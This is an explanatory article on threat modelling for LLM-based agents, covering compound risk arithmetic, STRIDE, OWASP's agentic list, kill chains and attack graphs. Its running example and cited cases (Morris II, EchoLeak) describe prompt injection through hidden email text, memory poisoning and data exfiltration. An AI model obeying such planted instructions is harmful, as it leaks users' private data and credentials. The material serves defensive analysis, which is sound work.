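# Threat modelling when weaknesses compound across layers

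## What adding up component risks assumes

Threat modelling is a structured way of setting out what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and how. Engineers developed it for ordinary software and now apply it to systems that contain language models. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the result is good enough.

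A common way to assess what can go wrong in a system is to list its parts, score each one for how likely it is to fail and how much harm the failure would do, and add up the scores. How well the total reflects the system's overall risk depends on how the failures relate to one another.

### An email assistant and its parts

Take an assistant that reads a person's email, answers routine messages and remembers preferences from one week to the next. It is an agent, which here means a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. It has four components, or parts that an analyst can assess alone:

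- the model, which reads text and decides what to do;
- the memory, which keeps notes between sessions;
- the tools, with which the model searches the mailbox and sends messages;
- the credential, a stored access key with which the tools log in to the mail server as the user.

In this subject, a layer is a level of the system's architecture, not a line of defence. The model, memory, tools, infrastructure and other agents are all separate layers. A safeguard is a defence meant to stop a harm even if other defences fail. For example, the assistant's developer might add a filter that scans incoming mail for hidden commands and a rule that the user must confirm any message to a new address.

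Such safeguards mostly have to stop prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a stranger might send the user an email whose last line, in white type on a white background, asks the assistant to forward all password-reset messages to an outside address. The assistant has to read the email to do its job, and both the user's wishes and the stranger's sentence reach the model as text. Without tools, the worst outcome would be a bad answer. Maloyan (2026) points out in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that once a model has tools, a weakness in handling text becomes a weakness in what the system does.

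For this reason, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) assigns risk to a deployment rather than to a model. It describes a deployment as the model together with the process that assembles its prompts, the data it can reach, its tools, its authority, and the people who oversee it. Two companies can run the same model and face very different risks if one allows it only to read mail and the other allows it to send mail.

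### The risk table

A per-component assessment of the assistant might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and each likelihood is the chance that the failure occurs during one attack.

| Component | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Follows an instruction hidden in an email | 0.1 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Memory | Stores a stranger's text as the user's own rule | 0.1 | $1,000 | $100 |
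| Tools | Send private mail to an unapproved address | 0.1 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Credential | Leaks, so that a stranger can log in | 0.02 | $20,000 | $400 |
| Total | | | | $1,200 |

Multiplying likelihood by impact is standard practice. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. NIST's more recent *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (enterprise risk management), published in 2025, sets out a risk register with one row per risk and a column for the product. In one example, security staff put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 60% and the most likely loss at $2 million, which gives an exposure of $1.2 million. Because the 60% is the chance of an attack and the $2 million is the loss from a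 successful one, the multiplication assumes that every attack succeeds.

Tables like this are good for ranking risks. The developer can see that the send tool deserves attention before the memory does, and managers can put rows from many departments into one list and compare them with the losses they are prepared to accept. NIST's glossary calls merging the rows *risk aggregation*, which it defines as combining several risks into one to understand the overall risk better.

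If the damage in each row simply adds to the damage in the others, the total of $1,200 is the correct average loss per attack. This is true even if the failures depend on one another, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The total stops being correct when failures together do harm that none of them does alone. Suppose a stranger who gets the model, the memory and the send tool to fail in the same attack can take over the user's bank account, at a cost of $100,000. No row includes that loss. It raises the average by $100,000 times the chance that all three failures occur, and that chance can't be calculated from the table.

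Some scoring systems adjust for combinations. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a platform for tracking threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The platform scores each threat from 0 to 10 with a weighted sum of four factors, and multiplies the score by 1.15 if the threat involves chaining several tools. A threat with a base score of 6.0 rises to 6.9 and stays in the "Medium" band. The multiplier is the same whichever tools are in the chain and whatever else has already failed. Barker, Groom and Hogan, who study the same problem for crewed and uncrewed ships, classify dependent risks separately from independent ones and conclude that aggregate figures should support detailed assessments, not replace them.

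### At least one failure, or all of them

Call the first three failures in the table A (the model obeys the hidden instruction), B (the memory stores it as a standing rule) and C (the send tool delivers private mail to the stranger). Each has a probability of 0.1. For the event that at least one of them occurs, addition gives a ceiling that always holds:

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

Adding the probabilities counts an attack with two failures twice and never misses an attack with one, so the sum can overstate the chance of at least one failure but cannot understate it. In this example, that chance is at most 0.3. This upper bound is Boole's inequality, which *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) uses for chains of any length because it needs no assumption about dependence. The chance of at least one failure also cannot be lower than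 the largest single probability, 0.1. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same limits in terms of success. If three stages are each right 90% of the time and the chain needs all of them to be right, it produces a correct result between 70% and 90% of the time.

The stranger, however, wants all three failures. They form an attack path, a sequence of steps, each made possible by earlier ones, that ends at the attacker's goal. Completing it requires a joint failure, the event that several components or safeguards fail on the same occasion, and the figure of 0.3 is no estimate of that event's probability. The rule that always gives the right answer is the chain rule:

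P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

NIST uses a two-step calculation to estimate the likelihood that a known group successfully attacks a health information system. Analysts see a 70% chance that the group targets the system and a 30% chance that its attack would succeed, and multiply these to get 21%. Multiplying is valid because the 30% is the chance of success if the group attacks.

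The scores in a per-component table have no such condition, so multiplying them is right only if the failures are independent. Two failures are independent if learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. With three or more, learning about any combination of the others must not change the probability of any one failure either. If the failures are independent, the stranger's chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one attack in a thousand.

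Without independence, the single probabilities fix only a range. For n failures with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n occur) ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states these limits, called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, for the successes of agents working together. The same inequality holds for failures. No one can tighten either limit without further information. For the email assistant, the limits are 0 and 0.1, and the upper limit is a hundred times the product.

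Now suppose that each failure makes the next more likely. The hidden instruction tells the model to save it as a rule, so once the model obeys, the chance that the memory stores it is 0.6. A stored rule looks like the user's own wish, so after both failures the chance that the send tool delivers the mail is 0.8. The chain rule gives 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048, which is 48 times the figure for independent failures. The bank account therefore adds $4,800 to the average loss per attack instead of $100, which is four times the $1,200 total for the whole table.

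This can happen even when the analyst has scored every component correctly. A score of 0.1 for the memory might be an overall rate, the share of all attacks in which the memory stores a stranger's text. That is compatible with a joint probability of 0.048, because the memory can fail in 6% of attacks along with the model and in another 4% without it. Or the score might be a bench rate, measured by testing the memory while every other component works properly. The memory's overall rate is then higher than its score, at 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. With bench rates, the chance that nothing fails is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, the same as under independence, because one failure makes others more likely only once it has happened. The chance of at least one failure therefore stays at 0.271, while the chance of all three is 48 times as high. A team that monitors only how often something goes wrong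 would see no difference between this system and one whose components fail independently.

Another way to combine scores along a path is to take the smallest. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which tests the models inside agents against attacks at single moments of a task, proposes this for attacks with several steps. It describes the result as a lower bound on the compound risk, since an attacker may have other routes. If the scores are probabilities, this reasoning is incomplete, because the smallest one is an upper bound on the chance of completing that path. Other routes raise the overall risk by an unknown amount, so the minimum is neither a lower nor an upper bound for the whole attack.

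### Dependence lowers one probability and raises the other

It would be a mistake to conclude that dependence always makes a system more dangerous. With each failure's overall rate held at 0.1, three simple cases look like this:

| Relation between the failures | All three occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same attack | 0 | 0.3 |
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Always together | 0.1 | 0.1 |

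When failures bunch together, fewer attacks contain any failure, and those that do contain more of them. Bunching therefore lowers the risk of harm when a single error ruins the outcome, as in a chain where each model works on the previous one's output, but raises it when harm requires every component to fail, as with an attack path or a set of safeguards.

Maloyan works this out for chains of language models. If each of d models errs with probability V under attack, the chain's result is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − V)^d. For three models and V = 0.1, this gives the 0.271 in the table. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, that all the models have the same error rate, and that no later model repairs an earlier mistake. Models from one family often share biases, which breaks the first assumption. If the errors are positively associated (roughly, if they tend to occur together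 in groups of every size, not only in pairs), the true probability is at or below the formula's. Repairs by later models also lower it.

Li measured an average correlation of about 0.3 between stage failures in a real pipeline, in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Li calculates that if two stages each fail 5% of the time, this correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from 0.0975, the figure for independent failures, to 0.0833. It also raises the chance that both fail from 0.0025 to 0.0167, nearly sevenfold.

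With three or more components, knowing exactly how often each one fails and how often each pair fails together is not enough to calculate how often at least one fails or how often all fail. Li constructs two cases in which each of three failures has probability 0.5 and each pair occurs together with probability 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 expected under independence. At least one failure occurs 73% of the time in the first case and 96% in the second. All three occur together 4% of the time in the first and 27% in the second.

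Measurements so far vary on how far real systems depart from independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent hands its work to another, scored by a fixed program rather than a model. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference. In Li's pipeline, running both stages on the same model produced no more dependence than running them on different models. Li attributes the dependence that did appear to inputs that are hard for every model, and on one of Li's two datasets the correlation was close to zero. The tasks are too different for the two studies to contradict each other, but neither justifies assuming independence without checking.

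Measuring how often stages succeed together can raise the guaranteed minimum for the chance that they all succeed. Using data from a four-stage pipeline, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated a minimum of 0.2455 from how often each stage and each pair of stages succeeded. Adding how often each group of three succeeded together raised the minimum to 0.4116, with no assumption about the form of the dependence between stages.

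### Four ways weaknesses compound

People who design risk registers know that the risks they list can interact. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against losing sight of the big picture, because parts of a model may depend on one another. NIST cites the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern power grid, in which several moderate risk events cascaded into a national emergency. It asks organisations to record risks that arise from interdependence and manage them by the same methods as simpler ones. That is reasonable advice, but someone still has to find the combination and estimate its likelihood. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) observes that many early assessments list individual threats without showing how they form a path from an entry point to an attacker's goal.

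Weaknesses compound in four ways:

- One weakness can enable another, as the obedient model did for the memory and the send tool, and an attack graph, a diagram of all known attack paths, represents this kind of link.
- Harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole, as when one tool may read private mail, another may post to a public website, and the two together can publish what neither could publish alone.
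- Errors can spread in a cascade, a process in which a failure in one component causes failures in others that depend on it, or in the words of *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), "local disruptions propagate through connected structures".
- Safeguards can share a common cause, one condition that makes several of them fail together, as when a mail filter and the assistant behind it run on the same model and both miss the same hidden instruction.

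Enabling and spreading both raise the probability of later failures given earlier ones, so an analyst who knows the order of events can use the chain rule to correct the product of the separate failure rates. Spreading, unlike enabling, needs no attacker, since a wrong date in the assistant's memory can lead to a string of wrong replies. When failures share a cause, there may be no order to follow. The filter's failure does not cause the assistant's, but the chance that both fail can still approach the smaller of their two failure rates. A developer who multiplied those rates to justify having two safeguards may therefore have underestimated the risk.

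Risks that arise when harmless components combine are even harder to capture in a per-component table. If two tools each work as designed but together cause a leak, the table gives each a failure likelihood of zero, so the sum and the product are also zero. Boole's inequality still holds, but it gives an upper bound only on the probability that at least one of the listed failures occurs, and the leak is not on the list.

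## How published frameworks list and link threats to AI agents

Analysts usually start a threat model from a published framework, which supplies a set of threats to look for and a format for recording them. Some formats cover only individual threats, while others also include the links between them. In the email assistant, for example, a stranger's rule mostly gets stored in memory after the model has obeyed the stranger.

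### Counting threats element by element

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software, sorts threats into six categories. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) lists them as spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

In the standard form, STRIDE per element, the analyst draws the system as a diagram of outside parties, processes, data stores and the data flows between them. The analyst then takes each element in turn and writes down a threat for each category that applies. Spoofing and repudiation usually apply to an outside party, all six categories apply to a process, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data store or a data flow.

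A simple diagram of the email assistant has two outside parties (the user and the stranger), two processes (the model and the program that runs its tools), three stores (the memory, the mailbox and the credential) and six data flows. That gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 6 × 3 = 43 threats to consider. The stranger's attack appears as three of these, and the form does not connect them. The first is elevation of privilege at the model, which acts on a stranger's words with the user's authority. Next comes tampering at the memory, and then information disclosure on the flow from the tools to the mail server.

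Recording the links would take far more work than recording the threats. The 43 threats form 1,806 ordered pairs in which the first might enable the second, and 74,046 ordered sequences of three. Most of these combinations make no sense, but the method has no rule for finding the ones that do.

Huang instead objects that STRIDE has no categories for attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and does not explicitly consider how several agents affect one another. Adding categories would fill the first gap but would not link the listed threats to one another.

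### Lists with an entry for cascades

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of web security flaws, published a list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries:

- ASI01, agent goal hijack
- ASI02, tool misuse
- ASI03, identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04, supply-chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05, unexpected code execution
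- ASI06, memory and context poisoning
- ASI07, insecure communication between agents
- ASI08, cascading failures
- ASI09, exploitation of human trust in agents
- ASI10, rogue agents

ASI08, the entry about links, gets one sentence in the launch statement, on false signals that pass through automated pipelines with growing effect, and is one of four entries without a named incident. An early draft of the entry, Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, describes one compromised or malfunctioning agent setting off a chain reaction across connected agents. According to SC Media, the published list treats a cascade as an initial defect that is amplified into system-wide impact, with symptoms such as rapid propagation and spread from one customer's part of a system to another's.

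*Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, explains that ASI08 differs from other entries in covering how a fault spreads, not where it starts. The fault may begin with a model's hallucination, false text in memory, a hostile prompt or bad output from a tool. Some of these starting points have their own entries, so an analyst who finds that poisoned memory could start a cascade will tick both ASI06 and ASI08. The finished list won't show that the two are connected. Analysts may also disagree about which entries to tick. *Risk Evolution*, from the security company Lakera, places the spread of a compromise between agents under ASI07 and ASI04.

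OWASP notes in version 0.8 of its separate scoring system for agent risks that the most common risks "often overlap or reinforce each other", and it deliberately repeats some material across entries. The document still gives cascading failures their own score, alongside those for tool misuse and memory manipulation, where a cascade may begin. Adding up the ten scores could therefore count the same harm twice, and the total would not show which weaknesses connect.

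Huang proposes the MAESTRO framework to address the gaps in STRIDE. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem in which agents meet users and other agents. Huang lists 50 threats under these layers and five that cross between them: supply-chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one part of a system to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and cascades of misaligned goals.

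One of Huang's examples is a complete attack path. An attacker exploits a weakness in the container infrastructure, the software environment the agent runs in, and gains access to the running agent. The attacker then plants malicious data in the agent's data store, and the model is trained on that data at its next update.

Analysts have to find such paths themselves in the third of MAESTRO's six steps, by studying the interactions between layers and considering how a weakness in one could affect the others. The seven layers form 42 ordered pairs, and Huang gives no procedure for working through them. In the fourth step, analysts assess the likelihood and impact of each threat, which again produces a table with one row per threat. An analyst who had found the path from container to model would have to fit it into one row, or split it across three and lose the order.

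### A chain of seven stages

A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order. Security teams have used kill chains to describe network intrusions since at least 2011. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) adapt the format to applications that contain language models. They call the attacks promptware, meaning malware triggered by a prompt, and argue that the usual name, prompt injection, draws attention to the first step and away from the later ones.

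They reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which stages each one reached. The last column below is a tally of their case table.

| Stage | What the attacker gains | What it depends on | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Text in front of the model | A source that the application reads | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Actions that the model's training or instructions forbid | Initial access | 33 |
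| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of the available files, tools and stores | Initial access | 1 |
| Persistence | Instructions that survive into later use | Initial access | 17 |
| Command and control | A channel for sending new instructions | Persistence, and an application that fetches outside content | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Reach into other agents, applications or users | Initial access | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The harm itself | Tools and permissions that allow it | 36 |

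The lists have no equivalent of the third column. Command and control requires both of its preconditions, so a developer can rule it out by removing either one. The other dependencies are looser. Attackers can skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. For example, five of the 11 cases with lateral movement had no persistence. Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy.

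Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, attacks assistants much like the one in the running example. The attack has five stages. An email brings in the instructions, and a role-playing prompt gets the model to obey them. The email then stays in the user's mail database until the assistant retrieves it again. The assistant copies the instructions into its outgoing messages, which infect the recipients' assistants. It also leaks private data and sends spam.

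The same attack can look different in a list and in a chain. EchoLeak made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click from the user. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite it as an example of ASI01, goal hijack. Brodt and colleagues record four stages for it. One is persistence, because the malicious email stayed in the mailbox until a search retrieved it.

According to the paper's abstract, "at least twenty-one" attacks had four or more stages. The case table lists 22, 13 with four stages and nine with five. None has six or seven. Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown steadily longer. None of the three cases from 2023 had at least four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. The average length, however, rose from 2.7 stages to 3.8 and then only to 4.0, so most of the growth came early and rests on three cases from 2023. The sample also consists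 of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, and long attacks are more likely to become prominent than short ones. The cases show that long chains work against real products, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack on a given product is to reach that many stages.

### Assuming that the first stage succeeds

Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to work on the later stages by limiting privilege escalation, preventing persistence and remote control, containing lateral movement, and reducing the harm that the final actions can do. They count initial access as complete once the attacker's text reaches the model, whether or not the model obeys it. The assumption is almost certain to hold for an email assistant, since anyone can send the user an email and the assistant's job is to read it.

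Whether the model obeys is less certain, but no one can rely on it to refuse, because language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Vendors' updates make particular tricks less effective, but new tricks keep appearing. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the model obeys one hidden instruction in ten, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once, provided that the attempts are independent.

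Repeated attempts can also get past partial safeguards at later stages. With the earlier figures for the email assistant, an attack succeeds along the whole path through model, memory and send tool 4.8% of the time, and the probability of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 63%. Halving either the memory's or the model's failure rate lowers this probability to 38%. Making one step impossible, for example with a memory that accepts only what the user types into it, lowers it to zero. Repeated attempts are therefore a reason to prefer safeguards that block a step completely, whether the step comes early or late.

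Such safeguards also exist for the early part of the chain. Brodt and colleagues class the separation of instructions from data as prevention at initial access. For example, one model can handle the user's requests while another handles the untrusted text. This separation limits what the assistant can do with the text it reads. They find that every preventive measure they reviewed makes the system significantly less usable.

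The 36 cases offer some guidance on where to break the chain. Blocking persistence would have interfered with 17 of them. Apart from initial access, the final action is the only stage common to all 36, so limits on what the application may do apply to the most cases. However, most research has gone into the first two stages, and safeguards for the later ones are limited. Brodt and colleagues count seven kinds of safeguard against harmful final actions, three against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

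### Safeguards that read only one layer

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026) argues that if an early safeguard can't be trusted to hold, one at a different layer can't take its place. The survey sorts 116 papers into seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside packages and servers, and governance.

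It also sorts attacks by how long after planting they cause harm. That time can be zero, fall within one session, stretch across sessions, or have nothing to do with sessions, as when someone hides a trigger in a model during training. A delay makes the link between planting and harm hard to see. If a stranger's text enters an agent's memory on Monday and takes effect on Friday, neither session's record contains both events. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks of this kind.

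Sorting by layer also shows that one label can cover incidents that need different safeguards. Chu places two incidents under "Insecure Plugin Design", a category from OWASP's older list for language models. In one, a malicious package secretly copied outgoing emails to an outsider. In the other, project files made the coding assistant GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. The safeguard for the first is to check packages before installation, and for the second it is to isolate what the tools return. A team that knew only the label could easily choose the wrong one, although the choice of label was partly Chu's own.

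The survey's theorem concerns a safeguard whose alarm depends only on what it reads at layer i, which we can call Xᵢ. Suppose that an attack places its content only at another layer j, and leaves the distribution of what appears at every other layer unchanged. Then:

P(alarm given the attack) = P(alarm given no attack)

The result holds because the alarm depends only on Xᵢ, which has the same distribution with and without the attack. It holds in both directions, so neither lower nor higher layers can supply the detection that the other needs.

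The theorem is correct, but its conditions are very strict. An attack that changes only the memory layer does not alter what the tools do, so it does not send mail or empty a bank account. Once the stored rule makes the assistant forward a message, the attack is visible in the tool calls, and requiring the user to confirm new addresses can stop it there. Chu acknowledges that the theorem does not cover attacks that span layers or safeguards that read several layers, and observes that dangerous attacks often span layers.

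If a stranger with a stolen credential could write straight into an agent's memory, a filter on incoming mail could not detect it. Chu concludes that every layer needs its own safeguard. That follows if the aim is to catch an attack at the layer where it starts, but not if the aim is to stop it before it does harm.

### Failures without an attacker

A kill chain describes what an attacker does, so it does not cover a system that goes wrong without one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, fills part of this gap. Its premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". The report covers agents that a single organisation configures and deploys, leaves out adversarial settings, and concentrates on unreliable agents rather than deceptive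 ones.

The report describes six failure modes:

- cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's error becomes the next agent's premise;
- communication failures, in which agents misread or lose information;
- monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs;
- conformity bias, in which agents talk one another into a false consensus;
- deficient theory of mind, in which agents misjudge what the others know or intend;
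- mixed motives, in which each agent pursues its own target at the expense of the whole.

An invented example shows the first. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The last three agents each respond correctly to the number they receive, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

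The list also separates monoculture collapse from conformity bias, which look alike from outside because in both, several agents agree on something false. Monoculture collapse comes from a fault in the model the agents share, so it can happen even if they never communicate. In conformity bias, the agents influence one another, which can happen even in a vote if each agent sees how the others voted. Hiding the votes would help against conformity bias but not against a fault in the shared model.

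Reid and colleagues start from how the agents work together. A set-up that amounts to a single agent is exposed mainly to cascading errors, while a decentralised team is highly exposed to most of the six failures. This approach comes closer to recording links than a plain list does, because the arrangement determines which agents pass work to which. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to estimate how severe the failures would be. They recommend testing the agents together in stages, keeping the possible damage small at first.

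### The email assistant in a list and in a chain

A list prompts analysts to look for threats they have never heard of, such as memory poisoning. Checking ten items also takes much less work than examining 1,806 pairs. Shared names let teams compare findings, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that products from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services already refer to OWASP's agent threats or build them in. However, names differ even within OWASP, whose scoring system has its own ten and needs an appendix to match them to the Top 10.

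An analyst using the OWASP list would tick ASI01 for the email assistant's obedient model, ASI06 for its memory, ASI02 for its send tool and ASI03 for its credential. ASI08 is less clear. Henderson and Nagpal define a cascade as running across connected agents, and this system has only one, so the analyst could reasonably leave ASI08 unticked even though one weakness in the assistant leads to another. Snyk's wording, which includes tools and workflows, would justify a tick, but the tick would not show which weakness leads to which.

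In the kill chain, the same attack has an order. The email arrives, the model obeys, the memory keeps the instruction as a standing rule, and the send tool forwards the password-reset messages with which the stranger takes over the bank account. The order matters when the developer decides what to fix. In the earlier example, the joint failure of model, memory and send tool added an average of $4,800 per attack to the total of the risk table. Suppose that a fix rules out one component's failure and leaves the other rates as they are. The average saving per attack is then:

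| Component fixed | Saving counted from its own row | Saving with the bank account included |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | $500 | $5,300 |
| Credential | $400 | $400 |
| Model | $200 | $5,000 |
| Memory | $100 | $4,900 |

Considering the whole chain, fixing the memory is worth about twelve times as much as fixing the credential, because it breaks the path to the bank account. A developer who looked only at the individual rows would fix the credential second and the memory last.

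The kill chain gives only the order of events along one route, and the probabilities have to come from testing. If a hidden instruction could make the assistant forward a password-reset message immediately, the stranger would not need the memory, and fixing the memory would save much less than $4,900. To see whether a fix would leave another known route open, the analyst has to draw all the known routes in one diagram, called an attack graph.

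## An attack graph of a company network

Attack trees, which security engineers adapted from the fault trees of reliability engineering in the early 1990s, came before attack graphs. Both formats record the links between threats that a list leaves out. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and splits it into smaller goals. The attacker must achieve all of them at an AND branch but only one at an OR branch. A step that serves two routes appears twice in a tree but only once in an attack graph, which can also cover a whole network and several goals.

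### Three machines and three flaws

Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for NIST, explain the method with a small company network. Each kind of machine in it has one known vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on the machine:

- The web server, which anyone on the internet can reach, has a flaw in its Apache software that is hard to exploit.
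- The employees' workstations have a flaw in Internet Explorer that is easy to exploit once someone opens a malicious page.
- The database server, which holds the sensitive data, has a flaw in its MySQL software of medium difficulty. An inner firewall lets only the web server and the workstations connect to it.

The graph for this network has three kinds of node. Configuration nodes hold facts, such as that the web server runs Apache. Privilege nodes represent what an attacker may gain, such as the ability to run programs on the web server. Attack-step nodes connect the two. An attack step is an AND node because it needs all its preconditions. For example, exploiting the Apache flaw requires that the flaw exists, that the service is running, and that the attacker has a network connection to it. A privilege is an OR node because any one route to it is enough. For example, the attacker can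 get a connection to the database from either the web server or a workstation.

Nobody has to draw this by hand. MulVAL, the program that Singhal and Ou use, takes facts from vulnerability scans, firewall settings and public databases, and applies general rules to them. The rules are in Datalog, a language for logical deduction. One of them, simplified, looks like this:

`canRun(Machine) :- flaw(Machine, Software), running(Machine, Software), canReach(Machine, Software)`

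The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". A second rule lets an attacker who can run programs on one machine reach whatever the firewall lets that machine reach. Applied to the web server, the first rule gives the attacker control of it. The second rule then lets the attacker connect to the database, where the first rule applies again because the database has its own flaw. Applying the rules in turn produces an attack path that neither rule describes.

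The method assumes that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained. Without this assumption, the analyst has to track every combination of privileges the attacker might hold at one moment. Twenty privileges have more than a million combinations, but a graph that relies on the assumption needs only 20 privilege nodes. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, consider the assumption reasonable in most cases, though not all. The Apache flaw is a possible exception, since an attempt to exploit it may crash the web server and close that route. Defenders who notice an intruder can also take privileges away by resetting passwords or disconnecting a machine.

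### The chance of reaching each machine

So far the graph shows which attacks are possible, but not which are likely. Singhal and Ou therefore give each attack step a probability of success if all its preconditions hold. They derive the probabilities for the three flaws from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. One part of the rating is attack complexity, and they assign a probability of 0.2 to high complexity, 0.6 to medium and 0.9 to low.

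Two further steps depend on what employees do. An employee opens a malicious page on the internet with probability 0.8. If the attacker has taken over the company's web server, an employee picks up malicious content from it with probability 0.5. The company's administrator has to supply both figures.

Two rules then carry the probabilities through the graph:

P(attack step succeeds) = P(success given all preconditions) × P(all preconditions hold)

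P(privilege gained) = 1 − P(every step leading to it fails)

For the web server, the internet connection is certain, so the probability is 0.2.

A workstation can load malicious content from an outside page (probability 0.8) or from the company's own site (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The chance that it loads malicious content from at least one of these is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. Multiplying by 0.9 for the browser flaw gives 0.738.

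To compromise the database, the attacker must first control the web server or a workstation. The attack on the web server fails with probability 0.8. In that case, the attacker can take the workstation only through an outside page, which succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and fails with probability 0.28. The attacker therefore gets neither machine with probability 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, and at least one with probability 0.776. Multiplying by 0.6 for the MySQL flaw gives a 0.466 probability that the attacker compromises the database.

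These figures are for a determined attacker who tries every known route, and do not include the chance that such an attacker turns up. The table shows the probability that the attacker compromises each machine before and after four possible changes.

| Change | Web server | Workstations | Database server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Patch the web server | 0 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Patch the workstations | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |
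| Block workstations from the database | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Patch the database server | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0 |

Homer, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the calculation, give the 0.72 in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (2013). The NIST report prints 0.74 instead, but without the web server the figure is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Patching the web server would lower the risk to the database by only 0.04, because most successful attacks come through the workstations. An administrator might well patch it first, though, because it is the machine that outsiders can attack directly. Blocking the workstations from the database protects the database as much as patching them does, but leaves the workstations exposed.

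### The fewest fixes that break every path

A minimum cut is the smallest set of fixes that breaks every known path to a goal. For the database in this network, it is a single fix, the MySQL patch. If the company can't take the database offline to install the patch, the minimum cut has two fixes. The company could patch the web server and either patch the workstations or block their connection to the database.

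Fixes can look sensible one by one and still leave a path open. Singhal and Ou give a second example, in which someone at an office workstation wants full control of a database server. Two routes go through a file server and one goes straight to the database server. Their diagram shows that two firewall changes, each blocking one kind of traffic to the file server, together close both of the longer routes but leave the direct one open. Muñoz-González and colleagues analyse the same network with a probability for each exploit, and by their figures the two changes reduce the attacker's chance of success only from 0.087 to 0.072. All three routes end by exploiting the same flaw on the database server, so fixing it reduces the attacker's chance to zero.

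The smallest cut may also block traffic that the business needs. *FASHION* (Callahan, Curry and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that chooses network settings by weighing security against useful traffic. In the paper's small example, blocking one connection stops all four possible exploits, but that connection carries the company's most valuable traffic. When the program accounts for the value of traffic, it keeps that connection and blocks two others further in that carry less valuable traffic. The first host remains open to attack, but the attacker can no longer use the three exploits beyond it. Such changes are useful while a company waits for patches. The paper cites research in which patching 90% of vulnerable machines could take more than six months.

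### More flaws can mean less risk

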